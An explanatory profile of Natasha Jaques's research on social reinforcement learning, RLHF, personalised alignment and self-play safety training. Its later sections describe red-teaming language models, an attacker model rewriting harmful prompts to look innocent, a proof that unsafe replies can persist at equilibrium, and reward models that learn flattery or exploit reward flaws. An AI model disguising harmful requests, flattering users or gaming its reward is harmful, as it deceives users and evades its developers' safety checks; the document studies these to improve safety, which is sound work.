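# Natasha Jaques's talks and interviews on social reinforcement learning and human-centric AI

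## Who Natasha Jaques is and why she thinks AI should learn from others

Natasha Jaques is a computer scientist who studies how artificial agents can learn from one another and from people. She founded the Social Reinforcement Learning lab at the University of Washington in January 2024 and is also a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. According to the University of Washington, she earned bachelor's degrees in computer science and psychology at the University of Regina, a master's at the University of British Columbia and, in 2019, a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). At MIT she worked in Rosalind Picard's group on affective computing, the study of machines that recognise and respond to human emotion. Jaques then went to Google Brain, and from 2020 to 2022 she was also a postdoctoral researcher in Sergey Levine's group at Berkeley. In 2025 Schmidt Sciences,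 a philanthropic funder, made her an early-career fellow for work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

Jaques has made her case largely in talks and interviews. She gave a seminar called *Social Reinforcement Learning* at Oxford in 2021, and used the same title for faculty job talks at MIT and, on 7 April 2022, at Princeton. The podcast TalkRL interviewed her in 2019, at the end of her doctorate, and again around the start of 2023, when she spoke much more candidly than an abstract allows. She has since spoken at workshops of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, including on *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* in 2025. The most recent statement of her case is a position paper from June 2026.

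Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. The system's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network. In multi-agent RL, several agents learn in a shared environment, so each one's behaviour changes the conditions the others learn in. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then tune to answer users. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to which Jaques contributed early, tunes such a model towards outputs that people rate highly or appear to like. People cannot rate every output, so developers often train a reward model on human comparisons and use it to score outputs.

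One piece of mathematics recurs in her work. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

The KL divergence from P to Q is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as P puts weight where Q puts little. RLHF uses it as a penalty to keep the tuned model close to the original. Jaques's best-known multi-agent method uses it as a reward.

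### The argument

Jaques's argument begins with how people learn. "We discover almost nothing completely independently," she told TalkRL in the second interview, using her own work as an example: a researcher reads what everyone else has done and adds a tiny tweak. She considers this reliance on others a big part of what separates human intelligence from that of other animals. According to her lab's mission statement, social learning helps humans and animals acquire complex behaviour, adapt quickly and cooperate, and the lab studies whether algorithms that use social information can do the same for AI. In her job talks, she was more confident, concluding that such algorithms can make AI more general as well as more cooperative.

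Jaques also argued that nobody can assemble a dataset that covers everything on the road, because the world keeps changing and new things keep appearing. As an example, she recalled a Tesla accident that she thought the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had described, in which the car met a semi-truck carrying a semi-truck carrying a semi-truck and could not interpret it.

Jaques argued that an AI in an unfamiliar situation can learn from the people around it. She gave the example of a self-driving car whose route runs under a bridge where the road has flooded, a situation unlike anything in its training data. Driving on could wreck the car and endanger its passengers, but human drivers nearby are more likely to realise what to do, so she said the car should rely on their behaviour more than on its own training. She credited the roboticist Anca Dragan with a similar proposal, that an uncertain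 car should copy other drivers.

The bridge example supports her argument better than the truck example does. When she brought up the trucks again, the host, Robin Chauhan, replied that he recognises an oddly loaded truck by its wheels, whatever sits on top, so the fault lies in how the model represents what it sees. Jaques largely agreed, and speculated that adding language to an agent might help, since language lets one recombine familiar parts. Better perception might therefore solve the truck problem without any other drivers to learn from. A flood requires a judgement about danger, and the brake lights ahead can inform it, but only if other drivers are present, understand the flood and drive sensibly. Jaques sees the human skill as identifying who is worth learning from and when to trust others over one's own exploration, and she does not recommend copying everyone.

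In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make a stronger version of the argument. They object to research that treats the world as a fixed, external source of feedback. They argue that deploying a powerful system changes how everyone around it behaves, so the conditions it trained for no longer hold, and a system that optimises alone undermines itself. In the podcast, other people helped the machine cope with a world that changed on its own, whereas in the paper the machine is also a cause of the change. They propose remedies including testing systems against counterparts that adapt and designing them to preserve human agency. This is a position paper, and its central prediction about superintelligence, meaning an extremely capable solver of tasks, remains a conjecture.

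### Paying an agent for its influence

The oldest method in the *Social Reinforcement Learning* talks deals with coordination. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pay each agent partly for its score in a game and partly for changing what other agents do. Write a for the agent's action, b for another agent's action, and s for what that other agent can see. The influence reward is

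D( p(b | a, s) ‖ p(b | s) ), with p(b | s) = Σ p(b | a′, s) p(a′ | s),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ that the agent could have taken. The first distribution describes the other agent's behaviour given the action actually taken. The second is its average behaviour across the alternatives. With several other agents, one adds up the divergences.

Suppose the influencer walks north half the time and stands still the other half. A neighbour walks north with probability 0.9 when the influencer does and 0.1 when the influencer stands still, which averages to 0.5. The influencer's reward for walking north is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If the neighbour ignores the influencer, the reward is zero.

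Something like this happened in Cleanup, one of two games in which Jaques and colleagues tested the idea. Five agents earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent cannot harvest while it cleans. One agent trained with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so the others could tell from its movement that there were apples beyond their field of view. In the second game, Harvest, apples grow back more slowly the more heavily the group picks them. In both games, each agent has an incentive to take what it can, although all of them do better if they show restraint.

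Inequity aversion, an earlier method, penalises an agent when its reward differs too much from the group's, so agents must be able to see one another's rewards. The group's total scores at the end of training were:

| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
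| Influence, with a learned model of the other agents | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat standard RL, but none beats inequity aversion in both games. The version with a learned model matters most for Jaques's larger programme because each agent predicts the others' reactions itself, whereas the basic version needs direct access to the other agents' policies during training.

In a small test of whether influence leads to cooperation, one agent was trapped in a box while another could either free it or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. Standard agents opened the box in 0% of runs and influence-trained agents in 88%. But the test favours the method, because opening the box both helps the trapped agent and changes its behaviour the most. Blocking a rival's path would also change its behaviour. Jaques and colleagues concede that an agent may influence another in a non-cooperative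 way, and that the outcome may depend on the task. Their message-based version offers some protection, because nothing forces the listener to react and the listener's own actions earn only game reward, so a message gains influence only if acting on it helps the listener earn that reward. Consistent with this, the agents most influenced by messages also tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They add that this may hold only where agents meet repeatedly, since an agent that lies in a single encounter has no future influence to lose.

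### Searching for failures in advance

Learning from other people is one way for an AI to handle situations missing from its training data. In the second podcast, Jaques also suggests searching for such situations in simulation and training on them. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for doing this, called PAIRED. A developer supplies a simulator with some settings left open, such as where the walls of a maze go, and a network called the adversary fills them in. Two agents then attempt the same maze. One is the learner that the developer cares about, and the other is allied with the adversary. The adversary's reward, called regret, is the second agent's score minus the learner's.

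Three mazes show what this rewards. If walls seal off the goal, both agents score 0 and the regret is 0 − 0 = 0. If the maze is trivial, both score 1 and the regret is 1 − 1 = 0. If the second agent scores 0.9 and the learner 0.2, the regret is 0.7, so the adversary learns to build this maze. An adversary rewarded only for making the learner fail would get 0, −1 and −0.2 for the same mazes. It would wall off the goal every time, which teaches the learner nothing. If quick solutions score more, PAIRED also favours the easiest maze that the learner cannot yet solve, because the second agent scores higher on it. The mazes therefore have to get harder as the learner improves.

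Dennis and colleagues prove that the learner's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches a Nash equilibrium and the adversary and second agent together play their best response. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They acknowledge that multi-agent training may not converge to such a point. In 2020 they tested the agents on hand-designed mazes that none had seen in training. PAIRED agents solved the Labyrinth maze in 40% of trials and the one named Maze in 18%. Agents trained against the purely hostile adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither.

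In both job talks Jaques said that PAIRED agents "generalize more than 20x better" to unknown environments. Those success rates do not yield that figure. The advantage over the hostile adversary in Labyrinth is fourfold, and a ratio cannot be computed where the comparison agents scored zero. She may have had another measure in mind, but the percentages are the safer guide. They show a clear improvement, though PAIRED agents still failed most of the time on the hardest mazes.

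Two limits bear on her wider argument. Regret is only as good as the second agent, so a maze that is solvable but defeats both agents scores 0, the same as an impossible one. And the adversary can vary only what the developer has left open. It can rearrange walls endlessly, but it will never produce a flooded underpass in a simulator that has no water. PAIRED narrows the gap that Jaques describes without closing it, which leaves work for learning on the spot. (Her later safety research applies adversarial training to language models.)

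### Choosing whom to copy

In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), with Jaques as senior author, found that ordinary RL agents do not learn from an expert working beside them, and explained why. Suppose a novice watches an expert open a locked door but never reaches the goal behind it. The standard update multiplies each adjustment to the policy by the reward that followed. Because the novice's reward was zero, every adjustment is zero, and it learns nothing from seeing the door open.

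Their fix is to also train the agent to predict its own next observation. An opening door then produces a prediction error even when no reward arrives, and the network has to model what the expert does to reduce such errors. Nobody needs to tell the network which parts of the scene are other agents.

The test was a game in which agents visit three identical-looking tiles in a hidden order, earning 1 point for each correct tile and losing 1.5 for each mistake. Agents that trained alone and ordinary agents that trained beside experts both stopped after the first tile, which always earns a point. Agents with the prediction task outscored the experts in most runs, but in some they failed to learn at all. The successful agents waited while an expert took the penalties for finding the order, then followed that order. This strategy would stop working if every agent waited, and Ndousse and colleagues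 note that it is not cooperative.

In new environments with new experts, including mazes far more complex than the training game, the social learners outperformed both agents that had trained alone and agents trained to imitate. However, they came to depend on other agents. After about 500,000 episodes, one agent had become worse at performing alone. The researchers then switched it to a mix of 75% solo and 25% social training, after which it did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

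Novices in the game could recognise an expert by its colour. Agents changed from red to blue as they collected reward, and turned red again after a mistake. Cars at a real flooded bridge have no such signal of competence, and the authors list the absence of such cues as a problem for future work. The experts also had the same goal as the novices.

*PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption of shared goals. Its method (pronounced "sci-fi") separates what an agent's behaviour leads to from how much the agent values it. For each agent, it estimates "successor features", which are the totals of things such as distance covered or damage suffered that the agent's policy will bring about, with later amounts discounted. A list of weights represents the agent's preferences. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results gives the value of the policy. The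 method infers other agents' totals and weights by watching their actions, without access to their rewards. It can then replace another agent's weights with the learner's own to work out what copying that agent would be worth to the learner.

For example, a learner might compare another driver's policy, which would yield a distance of 5 and damage of 1, with its own, which would yield 2 and 0. Each unit of distance adds 1 to a policy's score. If each unit of damage subtracts 1, copying the driver scores 5 − 1 = 4 and the learner's own policy scores 2, so the learner should copy. If each unit of damage subtracts 4, copying scores only 5 − 4 = 1, so it should not. The learner repeats this comparison at every step, across all the agents it has modelled.

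Filos and colleagues tried this in a simulated highway with scripted drivers. When the scripted drivers shared the learner's goal, plain imitation learned fastest and PsiPhi-learning came close. When they stood still, imitation did very badly and PsiPhi-learning kept pace with ordinary RL. When they differed in preferred speed, lane and following distance, which Filos and colleagues consider the most realistic case, PsiPhi-learning beat every alternative. The learning curves average only three runs each.

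The method specifies whom to copy more precisely than anything else in Jaques's talks, but it has a weakness in the unfamiliar situations where she wants to use it. The estimate that a driver's policy will bring "damage 1" is itself learned from experience. Filos and colleagues' guarantee weakens as those estimates get worse, and also as the learner's preferences move away from those of every demonstrator. At a flood unlike anything in the data, the car would have to rely on its forecast of where the other drivers' behaviour leads when it has the least experience to base that forecast on. The experiments show that selective copying helps in familiar kinds of traffic, so applying it to the bridge example is still an extrapolation.

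### AGI, robots and driverless cars

Jaques is impatient with the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose label for AI that matches people across most tasks. "Nobody really knows what they're talking about when they say AGI," she told TalkRL around the start of 2023. She asked how anyone could expect AGI within five years when, by her account, the heads of self-driving companies put full autonomy twenty years away. If AGI means doing everything a human can do, she argued, it has to be able to drive. When people reply that AGI need not have a body, she wonders what it is supposed to do. The pace of progress still impressed and slightly worried her, and she said that if AGI just meant fast and highly disruptive advances, it had already arrived with ChatGPT.

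Her doubts were about embodied AI. She described a DeepMind project in which, by her recollection, some thirty people worked for two years on a simulated robot that followed instructions such as putting an orange duck on a bed, and it succeeded about half the time. She admired SayCan, Google's kitchen robot, but pointed out that a language model handled the words while separately trained skills handled the movement, so no single network did both. In the abstract of her NeurIPS workshop talk, *Social Reinforcement Learning for Coordination, Social Reasoning, and Online Adaptation* (2024), she asked why embodied agents in the real world are "still so dumb" if AGI is around the corner, and again offered social learning as the answer.

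Driverless cars have since progressed faster than the forecast she quoted, at least in part. Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, though within limited service areas. Robots have also advanced. The Social Reinforcement Learning lab's publication list of November 2026 includes work with Google researchers on a robot that plays table tennis at a competitive human level. The robot plays only that game, so it is still some way from the generalist she was asking for. Most of the lab's other papers from 2026 are about language models.

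## Learning from people's feedback, and from people who disagree

The agents in Jaques's multi-agent work learned from what others did. A chatbot can also learn from how people react to it, and Jaques was working on this years before ChatGPT. In the second TalkRL interview, which host Chauhan released on 14 March 2023, she traced a central part of RLHF to her 2016 work on generating music and molecules.

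### Staying close to the original model

Jaques's preferred example was molecules. A network that learns from a set of known molecules can produce realistic new ones, but nothing steers it towards those that would make good drugs. A network trained only to maximise a score for how easily chemists could make the molecule, she said, produces long chains of carbon that are useless as drugs. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) combined the two approaches by training a network on data first, then using RL to raise its score while penalising it for moving away from what it had learned.

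Write π₀ for the original model, π for the tuned one and r(x) for the reward of an output x. The tuned model should maximise

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β D(π ‖ π₀),

where E is the average over the tuned model's outputs, D is the KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible policy has a simple form:

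π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the short proof. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* gives J(π) = β log Z − β D(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose a chatbot has three possible replies, with original probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, one multiplies the probabilities by e⁰, e¹ and e³ to get 0.60, 1.06 and 0.20, then divides each by their total of 1.86.

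| Reply | Original probability | Reward | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.5 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0 |
| B | 0.39 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1 |

Without the penalty, the model learns to always give the reply with the highest reward, however unlikely that reply was to begin with. If reply C earned its reward of 3 through a flaw in the reward, a strong penalty limits how often the model gives it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the penalty matters even when the reward is perfect, because a language model that always gives its single best output has no variety.

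In the music experiment in *Sequence Tutor*, a network trained on 30,000 songs tended to get stuck, with 63% of its notes falling in stretches that repeated the same note excessively. Jaques and her colleagues then rewarded it for following rules from a composition textbook, and the excessive repetition almost disappeared. In 192 comparisons, listeners rated the tuned network's melodies as significantly more pleasing.

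The results for molecules were more mixed. The share of valid ones rose from 30.3% to 35.8% and they became easier to synthesise, but their average score on a measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The tuned network tended to generate simple molecules with a lot of carbon, partly because carbon was already very common in its training data. The penalty discourages outputs that were improbable under the original model, so it does little to prevent bad outputs that were already probable.

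Jaques's claim to have been early is well founded. Korbak and colleagues cite her papers as earlier uses of the objective that RLHF later adopted. *Sequence Tutor* acknowledges that its mathematics comes from an older branch of control theory. The paper's new step was to apply that mathematics to improving a pretrained sequence model. Jaques credits OpenAI's early work for the other half of RLHF, a reward learned from human comparisons.

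### Rewarding a chatbot when people sound happy

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used the same penalty to train chatbots on conversations with people. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) published a revised version, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. Both papers rely on implicit feedback, the signs of approval or frustration that people give in ordinary interaction, rather than ratings they are asked to give. The chatbot earned a reward when a user sounded happy, while frustration or confusion suggested that it had said something nonsensical.

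The researchers put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 46,061 pairs of user messages and replies. Users could also vote replies up or down. For the 2020 paper, the team computed 30 possible rewards from the text, such as laughter, positive sentiment and similarity between the user's words and the bot's, and checked which were higher for upvoted replies. Conversation length was not higher for upvoted replies. Jaques told TalkRL that length had also been very difficult to optimise, because the reward depends on the whole conversation.

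They then trained new bots on this fixed record, so that strangers could not teach a live system to be abusive. But an algorithm trained this way has to estimate the value of replies that are not in the record, and its estimates tend to be too high. The KL penalty helps by keeping the bot to plausible language. The researchers also computed each estimate several times with random parts of the network switched off, and used the lowest result.

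For the final test, 80 new people chatted with the bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a maximum total of 35. The two main versions with the penalty scored 12.18 and 11.30, compared with 8.70 for a bot trained without it. Because questions earned reward, the bot without the penalty learned to ask only questions and to make every sentence as long as possible.

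Jaques told TalkRL that training on these imperfect cues worked better than training on the thumbs up and thumbs down, because hardly anyone bothers to vote. The 2019 results partly support her. The bot trained on users' sentiment had a total rating of 15.40, compared with 13.00 for the bot trained on votes, but bots trained on laughter and on similarity did worse than the one trained on votes. By 2020 the gap had closed, with votes scoring 14.53, sentiment 14.40 and laughter 14.28, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. The highest score, 15.48, went to a bot rewarded for not repeating itself, which requires no human feedback. Implicit feedback did about as well as votes, so the stronger argument for it is that every message contains some.

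A more serious problem is that users rated the original chatbot, which had no RL, higher than the tuned bots, with a score of 16.03. The tuned bots did draw more of the positive reactions they were rewarded for. On a standardised measure of those reactions, the two main tuned versions scored 0.10 and 0.25, compared with −0.04 for the original.

Jaques and colleagues suspected repetition, since the ratings for diversity fell the most, from 4.05 to 2.65 and 2.30. On the podcast, she described an agent that had become overly positive, polite and cheerful, and joked that it was "the most Canadian dialogue agent you could train". She thought it had overfitted to a small dataset, and noted that RL optimizes for the best policy and does not reward variety for its own sake. Cheerful small talk is also plausible language, so the KL penalty would have done little to discourage it. In her 2025 NeurIPS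 talk, Jaques presented a separate method intended to reduce this kind of collapse in diversity.

Reading approval from behaviour has other risks. Chauhan pointed out that a user may want the model to write something scary, and then cheerful text doesn't indicate success. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin observes in the university's *Cross-Cutting Edge* that people often click on things because they are tempted or lack information about them, but recommendation algorithms tend to treat clicks as a sign of what people value.

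### What OpenAI did differently

Chauhan suggested that the 2019 work was in effect already RLHF. Jaques replied that there were "key differences". Her bots learned from feedback on particular replies, so the data had no scores for replies nobody had seen. OpenAI's reward model can score new outputs as often as the developer likes, which she thought was a good explanation of why the approach scaled. She argued that the human comparisons used to train it are also reusable, because they covered outputs from several models and captured what makes, for example, one summary better than another.

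Jaques was impressed by OpenAI's results with RLHF. By her account, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way outperformed a supervised one with 175 billion, so paying people for comparisons might cost less than training a model a hundred times larger. But she recalled that the reward model predicted human choices correctly only seventy-odd per cent of the time, and she suspected that training against it for too long caused the same sort of over-exploitation she had seen in her own bots. She would still bet on implicit feedback, though she admitted she might be biased. Users who rephrase a prompt until it works, or edit the model's output, show what was wrong with the output at no extra cost.

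Jaques also gave some of the credit to OpenAI's raters. As she recalled, OpenAI's first attempt to train a model to summarise text had not worked very well. A second did better after the company recruited raters who would agree with the researchers and answered the raters' questions in a shared Slack group. Choosing raters who agree produces cleaner data but excludes people who would have answered differently, and by the end of 2024 that exclusion had become her main complaint.

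### One reward for everybody

In a December 2024 interview with UW News, her university's news service, published as *New AI training method lets systems better adjust to users' values*, Jaques argued that "it's essentially the researchers at OpenAI deciding" what a model may say. She objected that ideas of what is appropriate vary with culture and from person to person. In the abstract of *Personalization and pluralistic alignment of LLMs via reinforcement learning fine-tuning*, a July 2025 workshop talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, she put it more technically, writing that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) assumes that preferences in the population have a single peak. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI serve people whose preferences differ.

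Standard reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being chosen:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)].

Suppose 60% of people always choose a short answer over a long one and 40% always choose the long one. A reward model with no information about who is choosing fits the data best by predicting a 0.6 probability that the short answer is chosen, which requires a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 in favour of short answers. A policy that maximises this reward gives everyone short answers.

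The KL penalty softens this, but not usefully. If the original model gave short and long answers equally often, β = 1 produces a 60/40 mix of short and long answers, and β = 0.1 produces 98% short answers. Everyone gets the same 60/40 mix regardless of preference, so people receive the length they prefer 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time on average, compared with 60% if everyone gets short answers.

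A choice between two outputs also shows little about how much the outcome matters to the person choosing. Jaques gave UW News an example from another paper, about a college's admissions chatbot. Most applicants are well off and slightly prefer not to read about financial aid, while a minority badly need the information. Because more applicants prefer answers without it, the chatbot learns never to mention financial aid.

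Averaging people's preferences can produce something that nobody wants. In one of her team's simulations, some users wanted a robot to go to the top right of a maze and others wanted it to go to the bottom right, and the robot learned to go to the middle.

### Inferring what a particular user wants

Her lab first addressed this problem with variational preference learning (VPL), introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024). Jaques was co-senior author. The method assumes that a hidden variable z influences each person's choices. In practice, z is a list of numbers that can come to represent anything that helps predict those choices, such as a preference for brevity.

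Training begins with several comparisons that the same person has made. A network called the encoder reads them and produces a probability distribution over z, which is wide if the comparisons leave much uncertain. The method then draws a value of z from this distribution and gives it to the reward model along with each candidate reply, so r(A) in the Bradley–Terry formula becomes r(A, z). The encoder and the reward model train together to maximise

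E[log P(the person's choice | z)] − D( q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z) ).

The first term rewards correct predictions of what the person chose. The second is another KL penalty, which keeps the encoder's distribution q close to a fixed starting distribution p.

In the example of long and short answers, one value of z might give short answers an advantage of 2 and another a disadvantage of 2. The model would then predict that a user with the first value chooses the short answer with probability 0.88 and a user with the second with probability 0.12, whereas the standard model predicts 0.6 for both. For a new user, the encoder estimates z from a few answers, and a policy that also takes z as an input adapts its behaviour. The method needs no demographic information. It also tracks its uncertainty about z, so it can choose the questions that would reduce that uncertainty the most.

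Comparisons reveal differences in reward but not its scale, so the model might learn rewards many times larger for one user than for another. This makes it hard to train a single policy for both. Poddar and colleagues address the problem with a pairwise classifier that keeps the rewards within bounds.

Jaques and her colleagues tested VPL on three simulated robotics environments and two language tasks. In the UW News interview, Jaques said that standard RLHF predicted people's choices with about 50% accuracy on these datasets, no better than chance, and that VPL raised accuracy by 10% to 25%. According to GeekWire's *University of Washington researchers craft method of fine tuning AI chatbots*, VPL could learn which responses a user would choose from four queries.

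These results show that the method can separate groups of users when the groups exist. It is less clear how much it would help real users, because the researchers had to synthesise the disagreement. Jaques acknowledged this, explaining that few public datasets contained people with genuinely different preferences. If a dataset contains equal numbers of users with opposite tastes, any model that ignores who is choosing will predict only 50% of choices correctly. Real preferences overlap more, so VPL would have less room to improve on such a model. She hoped to try VPL next on PRISM, a dataset of ratings on contentious topics from people in many countries.

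### From a vector to a description, and then to questions

At ICML, Jaques acknowledged that VPL has a weakness, which is that it is hard to train a language model to compress a large amount of text into a list of numbers without losing performance. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the numbers with a written summary. Its method, PLUS, uses RL to train a model to briefly summarize a user's preferences, characteristics and past conversations. The reward model then uses the summary to score replies. The two models train at the same time, so each adapts to the other.

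Nam and colleagues report that PLUS improves the accuracy of the reward model by 11% to 77% over the standard Bradley–Terry model. With new users and new topics, it improves on the best earlier personalised reward model by 25%. The summaries also work with models that the researchers cannot retrain. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was given a PLUS summary, its replies won 72% of comparisons against its default replies. Users can also read a summary in plain words and object if it is wrong, which they could not do with a list of numbers.

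VPL and PLUS both depend on information that the user has already provided. The third technique in the ICML talk, which Jaques also presented at NeurIPS in 2025, trains a model to learn more about the user during the conversation. Most RL for language models optimises a single response, but this technique covers a whole conversation and adds a curiosity reward when the model's estimate of the user becomes more accurate. As a simplified example, suppose the model initially gives equal probability to a user being a beginner or an expert. A question whose answer raises the probability of the correct description from 0.5 to 0.9 would earn a reward of 0.4, while one whose answer leaves the probability unchanged would earn zero. According to Jaques, the model learns to ask useful questions and adapts to new users where standard multi-turn RLHF cannot.

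Rewarding a model for learning about people resembles the influence reward from Jaques's multi-agent work, since both reward an agent for something other than success at the task. It departs from her 2019 view that people should give feedback without any extra effort, because a model that asks questions takes up some of the user's time. The reward for learning about people therefore has to be balanced against the reward for helping them.

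### Bias and flattery

UW News asked Jaques whether a personalised system could reproduce people's biases and lead them away from facts. "I think you might not want to personalize every type of information," she replied, adding that catering to the individual may not be the best approach. She referred to *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by other researchers at the University of Washington, which discusses alternatives. One is to present all the possible answers and let the user decide. Another is to model how preferences are distributed across the population, and she described VPL as a technical approach to that. She also told GeekWire that preferences for misinformation are something to watch out for with VPL.

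These answers include a concession about bias but no solution to it. VPL does learn a distribution of preferences, but it does so to cater to individual users. Jaques also told UW News that RLHF is the only technique available for addressing bias in AI models. If so, adapting RLHF to each user could undo the correction for users who prefer biased answers.

The interview did not cover flattery, where the case for averaging is strongest. Suppose half of all users believe some disputed claim, half reject it, and everyone picks the reply that confirms their own view 80% of the time. Each side's reply is then chosen with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so a single reward model learns no preference for either side. A personalised one learns a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 in favour of whatever each user already believes. Ordinary RLHF can also produce flattery when users reveal their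 opinions in the conversation, but a personalised model could carry over opinions from earlier conversations, even when the user asks a neutral question.

The comparisons don't distinguish a preference for short answers from a preference for being told that one is right. Somebody therefore has to decide which preferences a system should follow, as Jaques's answer to UW News implies. In the same interview she called it "a little scary" that researchers at a handful of companies decide what models may say. Personalisation would let users make many of those decisions, but under present arrangements the researchers would still decide its limits.

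## Safety training as a game between attacker and defender

Developers want a chatbot to refuse certain requests no matter who makes them. In *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (2025), a talk at a workshop run by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Jaques argued that current training cannot guarantee these refusals. She said that more than a billion people use language models every week and that nothing ensures the models won't tell one of them how to build a bomb.

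Jaques blames the way companies red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find prompts that draw harmful answers. By her account, a red team attacks a fixed version of the model, then passes its successful attacks to a production team, which trains the model to resist them. She called this "fundamentally the wrong approach", although it is convenient for the company. An attacker facing a fixed model settles on whatever works best, so it keeps finding the same few weaknesses while users come up with new ones.

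In *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, a 2026 workshop talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Jaques extended this diagnosis to manipulation and to the way models distort people's writing. She argued that safety training treats the user as a static environment, when users are "best-responding agents" who adapt to the model's behavior. That describes a determined attacker better than it describes most users, but a safety guarantee has to cover determined attackers. Her picture of company practice is partly out of date, since *GPT-Red* (2026) describes large-scale training at OpenAI in which an attacker and a varied set of defenders learn at the same time.

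### A model that attacks itself

Jaques's alternative is Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. Jaques was one of the paper's two senior authors. Her earlier maze method, PAIRED, also trained an agent against an adversary, but in Self-RedTeam a single language model plays both attacker and defender, which is called self-play.

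Half of the rounds start from a harmful prompt and half from a harmless one. As the attacker, the model rewrites harmful prompts to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious. It then replies as the defender. Each side first reasons in text that the other side cannot see. A separate reward model, WildGuard, then labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether it was a refusal.

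Suppose the harm and refusal judgements are worth 1 point each. On a harmful prompt, the defender scores 1 + 1 = 2 for refusing and −1 − 1 = −2 for giving a harmful answer. On a harmless prompt, it scores 2 for a helpful answer and 1 − 1 = 0 for refusing, so a defender that refuses everything misses 2 points on every harmless prompt. The attacker gets the opposite score, which makes the game zero-sum. It also earns a bonus for keeping harmful prompts harmful and harmless prompts harmless, so that the defender still faces both.

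After each round, both sides' results update the same network. Jaques said that as soon as the attacker finds a weakness, the defender patches it, so the attacker has to look elsewhere and will "eventually cover the entire space of attacks".

Liu and colleagues tested the first part of this claim by training another attacker against a defender that never changed. Its attacks converged on a few themes even when the starting prompts had little in common, and by the end only about half of its rewrites preserved the original prompt's harmful or harmless intent. In an earlier version of the paper, the self-play attacks were 21.8% more diverse in meaning. These results support Jaques's view that fixed targets produce repetitive attacks, but they do not show that self-play comes close to covering every possible attack.

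### What the equilibrium guarantees

The talk's title promises "provably robust" safety, which rests on a short theorem. Let r(x, y) be the defender's reward for giving reply y to prompt x. The theorem assumes that r is −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for a safe one, and that a refusal always scores 0. Write V(A, D) for the defender's average reward when the attacker uses policy A and the defender uses policy D. Let A* and D* form a Nash equilibrium. Liu and colleagues argue by contradiction:

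1. Suppose D* gives an unsafe reply to some prompt x₀.
2. An attacker that always sent x₀ would hold the defender to −1. A* must do at least as well for the attacker, so V(A*, D*) ≤ −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would score 0 against A*.
4. The defender could therefore gain by switching to refusal, which is impossible at an equilibrium. So there is no such x₀.

The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt. Chatbots usually sample their replies at random, and for them the same reasoning guarantees only that the average reward for each prompt is at least 0. Suppose a defender answers one prompt helpfully two-thirds of the time, for a reward of 0.5, and unsafely one-third of the time, for a reward of −1, so its average is 0. If the attacker already holds the defender to 0 with other prompts, it gains nothing by switching to this one, and the defender gains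 nothing by improving its replies to a prompt the attacker doesn't use. The unsafe replies can therefore remain at the equilibrium.

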